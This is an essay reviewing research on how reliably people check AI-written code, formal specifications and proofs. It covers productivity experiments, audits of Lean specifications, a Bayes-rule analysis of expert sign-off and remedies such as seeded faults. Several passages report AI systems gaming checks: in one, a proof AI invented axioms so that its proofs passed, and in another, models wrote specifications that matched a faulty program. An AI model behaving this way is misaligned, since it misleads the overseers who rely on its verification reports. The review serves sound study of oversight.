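Developers now approve much code they didn't write. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites Google's chief executive as saying that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and engineers approve it. Few experiments plant faults in AI-generated code and ask developers how sure they are of each verdict. The closest is Kaufman and colleagues' experiment on AI-written postconditions, in which programmers rejected only about half of the faulty ones and were equally confident whether right or wrong.

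*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one.

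Beforehand, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterward, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but it had actually increased their time by 19%.

The developers in this experiment reported their own time for each task, and those times contradicted their overall impression. Nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so nothing in the work would have corrected that impression. Outside experts did no better, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%.

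The experiment is evidence that years of experience with a codebase don't give people an accurate picture of their own working process. It doesn't show whether developers can spot faults in AI-written code, or whether they know when they have missed one. A developer can be wrong about how long a job would have taken without AI and still be right that the finished code works. Becker and colleagues write that code accepted into these projects rarely contains mistakes, because the projects have high standards and another developer usually reviews each change.

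The slowdown was found with the AI tools of early 2025. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports on a larger experiment that began in August 2025. Developers who had taken part in the first experiment now needed an estimated 18% less time with AI (uncertainty range 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits needed 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks that AI probably did speed developers up by then, possibly by much more than these estimates. It reports that some developers kept tasks out of the experiment because they expected AI to help with them, and that many ran several AI agents at once, which made the time recorded for each task an unreliable measure.

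Using the later data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. If this difference holds up, it suggests that developers can partly tell which tasks suit AI even when they are wrong about the average benefit. Similarly, the NASA professionals could tell a good session from a bad one but overrated both.

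People's impressions have meanwhile grown more favorable. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents' median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. They also thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first experiment was recording a slowdown. The two results are not directly comparable, because value is different from speed and most of the respondents had not taken part in the experiment. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group, and METR suspects that they had the earlier results in mind.

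## Observations from deployed AI review and formally verified systems

In an experiment, researchers often know the right answers because they planted the faults. Records of real work cover many more decisions, but someone has to work out afterward which were right, and what we can learn from the records depends heavily on how they determine this.

### Bookkeepers who check an AI model

*Knowing What You Know* (Sinha and Pandey, 2026) analyzes six months of logs from an accounting platform where an AI model categorizes each transaction and a professional bookkeeper confirms or corrects the result. The 483 bookkeepers made 541,621 checks and confirmed the model's answer 71% of the time.

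Sinha and Pandey inferred the bookkeepers' confidence from their behavior rather than asking them about it, and scored each reviewer separately for each client. The score combined how long the reviewer took, how seldom they reversed their own decisions, and how many times in a row they gave the same kind of answer. The researchers judged whether a correction was right by whether it "survived", meaning that no other reviewer later overturned it.

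Decisive behavior was a poor sign of quality. Corrections by reviewers with high behavior scores survived 68.8% of the time, compared with 98.7% for reviewers with low scores. Among reviewers who rarely revised their decisions, Sinha and Pandey distinguish experts, whose corrections survived 99.2% of the time, from an overconfident group, whose corrections survived 5.2% of the time. The overconfident group had the higher average behavior score. Sinha and Pandey conclude that one has to check their results to tell a confident novice from a real expert.

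That is plausible, but the two percentages are weaker evidence than they look. Sinha and Pandey put reviewers in the expert group if at least 85% of their corrections survived and in the overconfident group if fewer did, so the groups' survival rates were bound to differ. This grouping didn't guarantee such a wide gap, but small numbers could have widened it, because a reviewer who makes only one correction for a client has a survival rate of either 0% or 100%.

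The published totals suggest that the numbers were indeed small. Reviewers made about 157,000 corrections, and 98.4% survived, so colleagues overturned about 2,500. Even if all of those came from the overconfident group, that group made only about 2,650 corrections, fewer than five for each of its 577 pairings of a reviewer with a client. Many people in the group may have confirmed nearly everything, which earns a high score for consistency. A high score doesn't show haste either, because an average of 30 seconds to five minutes per check earns full marks for time, while an average under ten seconds earns only half.

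A correction can also survive because nobody looked at it again. The same bookkeeper usually handles a client's books for months, so second looks may be uncommon. Survival also doesn't measure how often reviewers were right in the 71% of checks where they agreed with the model. Wrongly confirming the model's answer is equivalent to approving a faulty specification, and the study has no false acceptance rate.

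Survival stayed between 98.5% and 99.4% from a reviewer's first week to beyond the sixteenth, and Sinha and Pandey infer that calibration is a stable trait that people don't acquire on the job. But they counted weeks since the reviewer first checked that client's transactions, so a bookkeeper with 20 years of experience starts at zero with each new client. Survival was also already 98.6% in the first week, which left almost no room for improvement.

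Both authors work for Docyt, an AI bookkeeping company, so they have a commercial interest in showing that software can identify which reviewers are worth keeping. They nevertheless report that their own behavior score ranked the wrong people highest.

They also trained a second model to predict which of the AI's answers a bookkeeper would correct. In a test on other clients' records, bookkeepers had corrected 92.5% of the transactions in the 20% that this model rated most doubtful. But accepting the rest automatically would have let through 29.1% of all the transactions that bookkeepers had corrected. I calculate from these figures that about one in ten of the automatically accepted transactions would have been wrong by the bookkeepers' standard.

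### Faults in systems with proofs

Formally verified software provides a different kind of record, because experts have already chosen a specification and proved that the program meets it. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which run on several machines that have to keep their data consistent. The researchers found 16 faults by reading and testing the code.

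The faults were in the assumptions behind the proofs. The team found none in the protocols, the rules by which the machines coordinate, although it searched for protocol faults specifically and spent more than eight months on the work. Unverified systems have many protocol faults, so the proofs had evidently helped prevent them.

| Location of the fault | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once |
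| Assumptions about the surroundings | 11 | Chapar assumed that the network never loses or repeats a message |
| Verification tools | 3 | An IronFleet tool reported success when the program that searches for proofs had crashed |

Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of code so that the system no longer filtered out repeated requests. The altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that the guarantee, as they understood it, didn't cover repeated requests. Fonseca and colleagues still count the omission as a fault in the specification, because programmers generally expect such a system to handle repeated requests.

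The other specification fault was in a sample program for Chapar. The program read a post and, if the post said "Uploaded", was supposed to check that the photo was there too, but it checked that the post wasn't empty instead. A post that says "Uploaded" is never empty, so the check could not fail. Someone reading the line for its meaning would find it true, and would notice the problem only by asking what the check was for.

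Training in formal methods would help most with those two faults. Finding the 11 faults in the surrounding code, most of which made servers crash or hang, required knowledge of networks, files and memory limits. *Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026) describes the faults as bugs in the formal specifications and proofs, but Fonseca and colleagues found most of them in ordinary code that the proofs did not cover.

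Fonseca and colleagues recommend deliberately breaking a program to check whether verification then fails. This resembles searching for a losing plan that a robot's specification permits. Their tool made random changes to the part of IronFleet that handles requests. Depending on the function, it needed an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts to find a change that disabled the filter for repeated requests and still passed verification. They also suggest that people who did not write the specification should write its tests.

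More recent projects, in which AI wrote the proofs, have had similar problems. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software whose proofs all passed, but one routine, for the encryption scheme FrodoKEM, was wrong for all but the smallest version of the scheme. Only tests with known answers for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes an early version of an AI system that reported proving 97.1% of a library. An audit then found that 11 of the proofs rested on axioms the AI had invented and that another five broke other parts of the library. The developers had put their rules against cheating in the AI's instructions instead of enforcing them with automatic checks.

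A proof can also depend on unproved parts of the verification tools. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) reports that an AI agent's proofs had no gaps of their own but relied on a lemma in the verification toolkit that nobody had proved. The agent had proved 11 functions, but four of them only returned an error code, five only called one outside function, and two only passed the call along.

### Mistranslations into a proof language

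Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to prove the theorem. Trusting the proof doesn't require reading every line, but someone has to confirm that the final statement is Fermat's Last Theorem and that the definitions it uses have their intended meanings.

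The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number above 2. If a translator left out "positive" and allowed zero, the statement would be false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. If the translator accidentally required n to be both above 2 and below 3, the statement would be true and easy to prove but worthless, because no whole number meets that condition. Mathematicians would probably catch either mistake in a statement this short and famous.

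People often make such mistakes when they translate ordinary programming tasks into formal specifications. In *CLEVER*, Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote Lean specifications for 161 short tasks as a test for AI models. They spent an average of 25 minutes writing each one and 15 minutes reviewing each other's work. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three AI systems to audit the specifications and judged 80 of the 161 to be faulty.

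Claude produced the list of faults, and Thakur and colleagues reviewed and accepted every finding. People who read a ready-made explanation of an error may be inclined to agree with it, but other evidence supports the findings. In 77 of the 81 tasks where Claude had found a faulty specification or supporting definition, at least one of the other two AI systems identified the human-written specification as the problem.

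Of the 80 faults, 48 were slips in writing Lean. The most common was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For example, the specification for a program that finds the largest number in a list should be "if the list contains any numbers, the result is the largest of them". With "and", the specification requires the list to contain numbers, so no program can satisfy it when the list is empty. Another 21 faults came from misinterpreting the English description.

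Fluency in the notation should help people avoid the first kind, and researchers who knew temporal logic did make fewer errors than students when writing formulas. Sosso and colleagues also think automatic checks could catch many of these slips as people write.

Proving a program correct is a poor way to discover errors in its specification. Each of the three AI systems proved programs correct against 24 to 34 of the faulty specifications. Earlier automated testing had flagged only 18 of the 161 specifications. *WybeCoder* (2026), by another team, corrected several errors when it translated the specifications for its own use and had people review the results.

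The audit shows how many faults got past the original reviewers but not how many they caught. If 120 of the first drafts were faulty, the reviewers removed a third of the errors, but if 82 were, they removed almost none. No one recorded how sure the reviewers were of each specification, so we can't tell whether they had doubts about the 80 that were wrong. The same information is missing for the verified distributed systems. Publishing a proof implies some confidence in its specification, but researchers can't score that confidence as a probability.

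Comparing independent searches can give a rough idea of how many faults remain. In *Vero* (2026), two AI agents audited the specifications in a collection of verified software. One found 33 defects and the other found 30. They had 25 in common, so together they found 38 distinct defects. The capture-recapture formula used in code inspection estimates a total of 33 × 30 / 25, or about 40, which would leave about two undiscovered.

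But the agents looked for specifications that the reference program violated, that no program could satisfy, or that contradicted each other. A specification that is merely too loose, like the one that never mentions the guards, has none of these defects, so both agents would have missed it and the estimate would not include it.

### Specifications written by AI

AI models now write both specifications and proofs. Studies from 2026 differ widely on how good the results are, largely because they used different tasks and different ways of judging the answers.

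| Study | What the AI received | Test of the specification | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sosso and colleagues | English description, sometimes with examples | AI judged whether it was a defensible reading | 87.0% to 98.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | English description and a correct program | AI tried to prove that it accepted right outputs and not wrong ones | 28.05% for the best model |
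| Wang and colleagues | English requirement and a faulty program | Software compared it with known test results | 24% to 26% |

In Sosso and colleagues' audit, the AI systems apparently did much better than the people who wrote the original specifications, about half of which were sound. The comparison somewhat favors the AI systems, because a task counted as a success if any of several attempts produced a valid specification. The verdicts also came from the AI systems themselves, although the researchers inspected the best system's verdicts and found them reliable.

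*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models from late 2025 and earlier. The models' low scores partly reflect how hard the proofs were. The best model could prove that a specification accepted every correct output for only 30% of those written by human experts. A score of 28% is therefore close to what good specifications might have earned on this test.

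*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant study to oversight, because a reviewer usually doesn't know whether the program is right. The researchers asked three models to write formal specifications for 903 faulty programs, giving them each program's English requirement but not mentioning the faults. A faithful specification should make verification fail, because the program doesn't do what the requirement asks. The researchers could classify a specification as faithful for only about a quarter of the programs.

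Between 33 and 83 of the faulty programs passed verification, depending on the model. In more than half of those cases, the model had written a specification that matched the program's mistake, so a reviewer would see a successful proof that the faulty program met its specification.

With GPT-5.5, the best of the three models on this measure, 3.7% of faulty programs passed verification. Only 25% of the correct programs that Wang and colleagues tested in the same way passed. If half of all programs were faulty, about one in eight of those that passed would be faulty. A failed verification would be weak evidence of a fault, because most correct programs failed too.

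These results probably understate what AI can do now, because Wang and colleagues turned off the models' thinking mode and allowed the verifier only 30 seconds per attempt. Their automatic classification agreed only moderately with human judgments and left about 40% of GPT-5.5's usable specifications unclassified.

Some tools write specifications from the program alone. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *SpecSyn* that more than 90% of their tool's specifications are correct, where "correct" means that the specification matches what the program does. If a program sends a robot past a guard, a correct specification in this sense will permit that too. Such specifications can still help prove properties that a person has asked for, and the tool helped prove 1,022 of 1,421 of these, but someone had to decide which properties to ask for.

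### Choosing what to prove

Specifying a system took more effort than checking it even before AI could write proofs. In *Specification*, Rozier describes a study of an automated air traffic control system in which preparation took more than 100 hours of human work and checking took less than 10 hours of computer time. AI has made the difference much larger by taking over proofs that people once had to write.

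Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026). A person reading one line per second without a break would need almost six years to read them.

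People can read what Claude proved much more quickly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) summarizes it as a guarantee that the programs will exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. The guarantee covers 239 entry points for inputs under 64 megabytes and assumes a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

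Someone validating that statement has to decide whether the 239 entry points cover the functions that matter, and whether the model behaves like the machines people use. They also have to remember that a program can give a wrong answer without crashing. Still, the absence of crashes is an unusually easy property to validate, because almost everyone agrees that software shouldn't crash, whereas people agree much less about how a robot should behave near cyclists.

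The project also avoided writing a specification by hand for each library. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that software converted the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs, into formal specifications. Theorem, Anthropic's partner in the project, promotes a similar approach in *lf-lean*. People define a generator of specifications once, and machines then produce and check as many as needed.

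Reviewing the generator instead of each specification could be a very good use of an expert's time, because one careful review replaces many hurried ones. But, as with the reviewer who misunderstood "until", a single mistake in the generator could affect every specification it produces. It would also be harder to learn how reliable the expert is, because approving one generator leaves only one judgment that others can later check against the expert's stated confidence, compared with 123 if the expert had approved 123 specifications individually.

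Experts also have little guidance on how to do this kind of review. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar of leading researchers in formal methods and software engineering, and says that little is understood about how to validate a specification against what its user intends. One speaker described a large study of students learning to write specifications, in which none of the hints tested, including counterexamples, helped the students retain more. Their immediate performance improved only when they were shown exactly where the error was, and a reviewer at work has nobody to point that out.

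## How much weight expert sign-off can bear in AI oversight

People who rely on a sign-off rarely repeat the review. An operator about to deploy a robot may know only that a named expert approved its specification. How much this should reassure the operator depends on what share of the specifications sent to the expert are invalid, and on how often the expert approves valid and invalid ones.

### What one approval is worth

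Suppose 10% of the specifications a reviewer receives are invalid, and the reviewer accepts 80% of the valid ones and 50% of the invalid ones. These figures are illustrative, but the acceptance rates are close to those in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, where programmers accepted 74% of correct postconditions and 51% of incorrect ones.

Out of 1,000 specifications, 900 are valid and the reviewer approves 720 of them. The other 100 are invalid and the reviewer approves 50. That makes 770 approvals, of which 50, or 6.5%, are mistakes. Bayes' rule gives the same result for any rates:

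P(invalid, given approval) = πf / (πf + (1 − π)a)

Here π is the share of specifications that are invalid before review, f is the false acceptance rate, and a is the share of valid specifications that the reviewer accepts.

The approval has lowered the risk from 10% to 6.5%, which is useful but leaves most of the risk in place. The rule is easier to use with odds, because each approval multiplies the odds that a specification is invalid by f/a. For this reviewer, f/a is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. Reducing a 10% risk to 1% with a single approval would require f/a to be about 0.09, so a reviewer who accepted 80% of valid specifications could accept only about 7% of invalid ones.

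| Share invalid before review | After one approval | After two independent approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 6.5% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 38% | 28% |

The quality of the drafts matters more than the review when the reviewer is like this one. The bottom row is realistic for some collections, because an audit judged about half of the human-written specifications in CLEVER to be faulty.

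In the top row, the reviewer would reject 198 valid specifications and five invalid ones out of 1,000, so 39 out of 40 rejections would be false alarms. A team whose good work kept getting rejected would probably press the reviewer to be more lenient, and a more lenient reviewer would also accept more invalid specifications.

### A second signature

If a second reviewer with the same rates independently checks the 770 approved specifications, 576 valid and 25 invalid ones will have both approvals. The risk that a specification with both approvals is invalid falls to 4.2%. But 324 of the 900 valid specifications now lack at least one approval, and someone has to rework or defend them.

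A second reviewer who makes the same errors as the first catches none of them. Both approve the same 770 specifications, and 6.5% of those are invalid. If the second reviewer repeats the first one's answer on a random half of the specifications and judges the rest independently, 5.5% of the specifications they both approve are invalid.

Two approvals can even be slightly worse than one. Suppose that 40 of the 100 invalid specifications contain a fault that every reviewer misses, and that each reviewer accepts one in six of the other 60. Each still accepts 50 of the 100 overall. After two reviews, about 42 invalid specifications remain, but mistaken rejections reduce the valid ones to 576. The invalid share of accepted specifications therefore rises from 6.5% after one review to 6.7% after two. Each further reviewer would remove more valid specifications and hardly any invalid ones.

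Several results suggest that reviewers make mistakes on the same items. All participants in Vinter's pilot study mistranslated the same piece of Z. In the 2024 robot experiment, participants were right 65% of the time on average, but Hurley and colleagues report that only 32% were right on the hardest question. If two people each have a 32% chance of being right, both will be wrong 46% of the time, compared with 12% if each has a 65% chance. Only 10% of Kaufman's programmers noticed that one postcondition failed to remove repeats, so two of them working separately would both have missed it about 81% of the time.

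Affirmation bias, the tendency to approve, is weaker evidence of shared errors. Siu and colleagues looked for it in Greenman's data on people's judgments of whether a single trace satisfies an LTL formula. In one of three groups, people did well on traces that satisfied the formula but were not significantly more often right than wrong on traces that violated it. This suggests that the bias isn't confined to one robot game. But two reviewers who each accept half of the invalid specifications may accept different halves, in which case the second review is still useful. To measure the overlap, researchers would have to publish which items each person got wrong.

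Teams can also weaken a sign-off by resubmitting rejected work. Suppose a team may send a rejected specification, unchanged, to a new reviewer up to twice. An invalid specification then has an 87.5% chance of getting through and a valid one a 99.2% chance. An approved specification therefore has an 8.9% chance of being invalid, almost the same as with no review. An operator who sees only the final approval can't tell that earlier reviewers rejected the specification unless the file also records the rejections.

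### Asking for high confidence

An operator might accept only approvals that the reviewer calls "very confident". Whether this helps depends on resolution, as the three cases below show. Each starts from the 720 correct and 50 mistaken approvals.

| Correct approvals rated "very confident" | Mistaken approvals rated "very confident" | Approvals left | Share invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 539 | 6.5% |
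| 80% | 40% | 596 | 3.4% |
| 70% | 80% | 544 | 7.4% |

In the first row, the reviewer's confidence has no resolution, so the operator discards 231 approvals for no benefit. In the second, the confidence rating helps more than a second independent reviewer would and keeps just as many valid specifications. The third row could describe an expert whose remaining errors come mostly from a misconception.

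We don't know which row fits formal-methods experts, because the robot experiments included too few of them to tell. Until someone measures the calibration of a particular group of reviewers, it is safer to give their confidence no weight.

### Where oversight relies on sign-off

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including some used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias, and override or stop the system. The article sets no maximum error rate for overseers.

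These duties do not apply yet. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists Article 14 among the obligations the European Commission proposed to postpone, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments were in force by late July. The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*.

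When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. The rule is sensible, but face-matching software picks out people who look alike, so both checkers may well make the same mistake.

Some AI safety researchers would rely on sign-off even more heavily. Under proposals known as "guaranteed safe AI", software would prove that an AI system meets a safety specification, given a mathematical model of the world. People would still have to approve both the specification and the model. Because both have to be right, the risk of error is higher than with one item, whereas a second approval of the same item would lower it. If each item still has a 6.5% chance of being wrong after approval, and the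 risks are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 12.6%.

Mathematicians already work this way with AI-written proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, nearly half of them with code in the proof language Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who assumed that the Lean code verified the main theorem would have been wrong about one time in eight.

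Reading the statement can be a large job. The same Xena post describes a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means, and the blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones. The blogger considers the proof itself by far the best evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable for some errors. If the code defined one of the groups incorrectly, the list would probably be missing the real one, so the theorem would be false and could not be proved. But a definition that was too broad would make the theorem easier to prove, just as leaving out the guards makes it easier to prove that a robot meets its specification.

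### The panel that assessed OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof

In autumn 2026, OpenAI asked a committee of five physicists and mathematicians to assess an AI-written proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists as a well-defined mathematical theory. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. In their statement of 3 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) described their main task as checking that the definitions and problem statements in Lean matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

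In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues write that a computer can check whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether the theorem is the one OpenAI announced. They found that the theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills, which is the kind of fault a specification reviewer looks for. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction.

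The committee's review is a good example of experts adding something that a proof checker can't. The committee's approval carries more weight than a routine sign-off, partly because its members were experts in the subject as well as in the mathematics. One of them, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official description of the prize problem that the proof partly answers, so the committee was unusually well placed to know what the theorem was supposed to mean. The members also wrote their own tests instead of judging whether OpenAI's looked adequate, and a computer could then check the result.

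Few reviews can match those conditions. Five leading specialists spent weeks on one theorem, while other AI systems now produce formal statements by the hundred. We also can't infer from one success how often such a panel would approve a slightly wrong theorem.

The committee caused controversy by withholding the proof materials while it worked. It still thinks a short hold is useful, but it decided that a group shouldn't set a policy it also applies. On 25 November it released everything it still held and marked each item as unassessed. The label should help keep people from mistaking publication for approval, and the release lets others search for errors that all five members might have missed.

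### Experts judging AI safety research

Experts in AI oversight also have to judge work that has no known right answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to judge 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers saw each set of three proposals, scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their answers.

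The study measured how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of someone from the other discussion pair, so agreement that discussion partners reached by persuading each other did not count.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

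Before discussion, the researchers agreed only slightly more often than chance. Discussion did not raise overall agreement, but ratings of "strong" were more informative afterward. Averaging the partners' original scores did not produce this gain, so the discussion itself seems to have helped.

The 68% comes from only 65 comparisons. One researcher accounts for 30 of the 58 comparisons in a breakdown by researcher, and that person's agreement rose only from 59% to 62%. Agreement rose more for the other six, but together they account for 28 comparisons.

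Recordings of the discussions help explain why talking made only some judgments more reliable. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A colleague can correct such mistakes. But 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalize, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently.

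Baig and colleagues then built a benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart and was strongly confident about after discussion. They estimate that researchers agree on these pairs 77% of the time. The best AI model they tested matched the human choice 60% of the time.

The 77% "accuracy" figure measures agreement with another expert. If a right answer exists, and two experts are each right with probability p and make independent errors, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 77% would then mean that each is right about 87% of the time, and the initial 53% would correspond to about 62%, which is less discouraging. But if the experts share a mistaken belief about their field, they could agree often and still be wrong. The 77% also comes from pairs chosen for being clear-cut, so it would overstate agreement on everyday decisions.

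The researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each. A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. That is a fair criticism of the study as a measure of experts at their best, but it matters less if the aim is to learn how much to trust a hurried sign-off.

### Credentials and measured performance

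The case for choosing experts to do this work is strong. In the experiments on Z and LTL, people who knew the notation better usually made fewer mistakes. According to Xena, someone who knows Lean can usually tell easily whether a formal statement matches the informal one, at least when the statement doesn't depend on thousands of lines of new definitions. Experts also know which tools to use and which colleagues to ask, but participants in the experiments mostly had neither available.

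Goldfarb and colleagues argue that experts judge differently from novices, and more accurately. In their example, a novice reading medical advice from an AI system might react to its tone or length, while a clinician would check whether it recognized an emergency and whether its confidence fit the evidence. Most of the team works for Forum AI, which builds expert panels to evaluate AI systems, so the team has an interest in the conclusion.

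Its data suggest that experts can be consistent when they have clear criteria. Two experts who applied written standards to AI news reporting reached agreement scores between 0.69 and 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The safety researchers in TASTE also had a rubric, but it left more to their judgment. The team argues for turning expert judgment into explicit procedures, citing research going back to the 1950s in which simple rules often outperformed doctors' unstructured judgment.

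A credential is still not good evidence that a particular approval is correct. Suppose that formal training lowers the false acceptance rate from 50% to 40% and changes nothing else. Approval by one expert would then reduce a 10% risk to 5.3%, compared with 6.5% for one untrained reviewer and 4.2% for two independent untrained reviewers. An expert has to be much better than an untrained reviewer before one expert approval can replace two independent untrained ones.

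A credential in logic also doesn't show that its holder knows what the robot must avoid. If a logician and an expert on the robot's hazards both have to sign, each should state what their signature covers. They are also likely to share fewer errors than two logicians would, though nobody seems to have tested this on specifications.

Organizations can measure a reviewer's performance instead of inferring it from a credential. Forum AI gives candidates for its panels practice cases, some of which already have agreed scores. According to Goldfarb and colleagues, Forum AI uses these cases to see how carefully candidates reason, and does not check whether their answers match the agreed scores. This may identify thoughtful people, but it doesn't provide the figures needed to apply Bayes' rule.

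### Remedies and the evidence for them

Researchers have tested two ways to help people check specifications. Translating formulas into English or decision trees made no clear difference to accuracy, and neither did active learning, in which participants drew their own example plans. The evidence for most other remedies comes only from other fields.

| Remedy | Tested on specification checking? | Closest evidence |
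|---|---|---|
| Seeded faults with known answers | Only as a way to score people in experiments | A small test of a chatbot |
| Automatically generated counterexamples | Not as an aid to validation | NASA programmers noticed 70% of the faults their tests exposed |
| Choosing between specifications | No | A prediction from signal detection theory |
| Independent reviewers | No | Medians of many forecasts beat most individuals |
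| Recorded probabilities | No, only verbal ratings | Forecasters with scored probabilities were well calibrated |

Seeded faults would supply the missing acceptance rates. An organization would mix specifications with known answers into a reviewer's ordinary work and count how many the reviewer approves. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) describes a similar protocol for testing AI systems on chemistry, which pairs a verified case with versions that each change one fact. The verified case is needed to expose an evaluator who catches every fault by objecting to everything.

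In a pilot, the free version of ChatGPT identified three of five planted errors when given an ordinary request to evaluate the results, and the other two only after the user mentioned that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong. It also raised speculative doubts about the correct data. People may behave similarly, so a reviewer who knows that a batch is a test will probably look harder than usual. The seeded specifications therefore have to look like ordinary ones, and someone must make sure none reaches a real system.

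Proving that a reviewer rarely accepts faults takes many cases. An organization would have to see the reviewer catch 40 seeded faults in a row to be 95% confident that the false acceptance rate is below about 7%, the level needed to cut a 10% risk to 1%. Even then, the result would hold only for faults like the ones it had planted.

Automatically generated counterexamples would spare reviewers from having to imagine a losing plan themselves. If the figures from the NASA experiment applied here, software would produce a losing plan for 62% of invalid specifications, and the reviewer would recognize 70% of those plans as failures. Combined with ordinary reading, and if the two methods caught faults independently, this would lower the false acceptance rate from 50% to about 28% and the risk after approval to 3.8%. That is a slightly larger gain than a second independent reviewer would bring,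 but the estimate depends on figures borrowed from a different setting.

Hurley and colleagues suggest showing a diverse set of low-robustness plans, the ones that only just satisfy the formula. For F[0,30](at goal), such a plan barely reaches the goal, and it is no more likely than any other to pass a guard. Diversity would probably matter more than low robustness for exposing an omission, because the plans would have to differ widely in ways the formula doesn't mention.

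Asking people to choose between two specifications would stop them from simply approving the one in front of them. In the signal detection model, a reviewer who accepts 80% of valid and 50% of invalid specifications would be right at most about 66% of the time when judging them one at a time, with equal numbers of each. The same reviewer would be right 72% of the time when choosing between two specifications, exactly one of which is valid. Comparison might help with omissions more than the model predicts, because a clause about guards in one specification makes its absence from the other easier to notice.

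Both specifications may be invalid, so reviewers would need the option to reject both. That brings back some of the original problem of judging whether a specification is valid. The order may also matter. In TASTE, swapping two proposals changed some AI models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. Any trial with people should vary the order and check for the same effect.

Forecasting research provides good support for using independent reviewers, but forecasters' errors partly cancel out because some people guess too high and others too low. If reviewers all misread "until" in the same way, their errors would not cancel out. Organizations could plant faults deliberately to see which ones each reviewer misses, then pair reviewers who miss different ones. This is more informative than choosing the two reviewers with the best individual scores.

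Reviewers could record probabilities with little effort, writing "85% likely to be valid" instead of "approved", and others could later compare these estimates with the results. Recording probabilities wouldn't by itself make reviewers more accurate, and nobody can score the estimates without known answers. Deliberately seeded faults would provide those answers within weeks instead of after a failure. Calibration training might then correct a reviewer's general overconfidence, though in earlier experiments it did little to improve resolution, which is how well a reviewer's probabilities separate valid cases from invalid ones.

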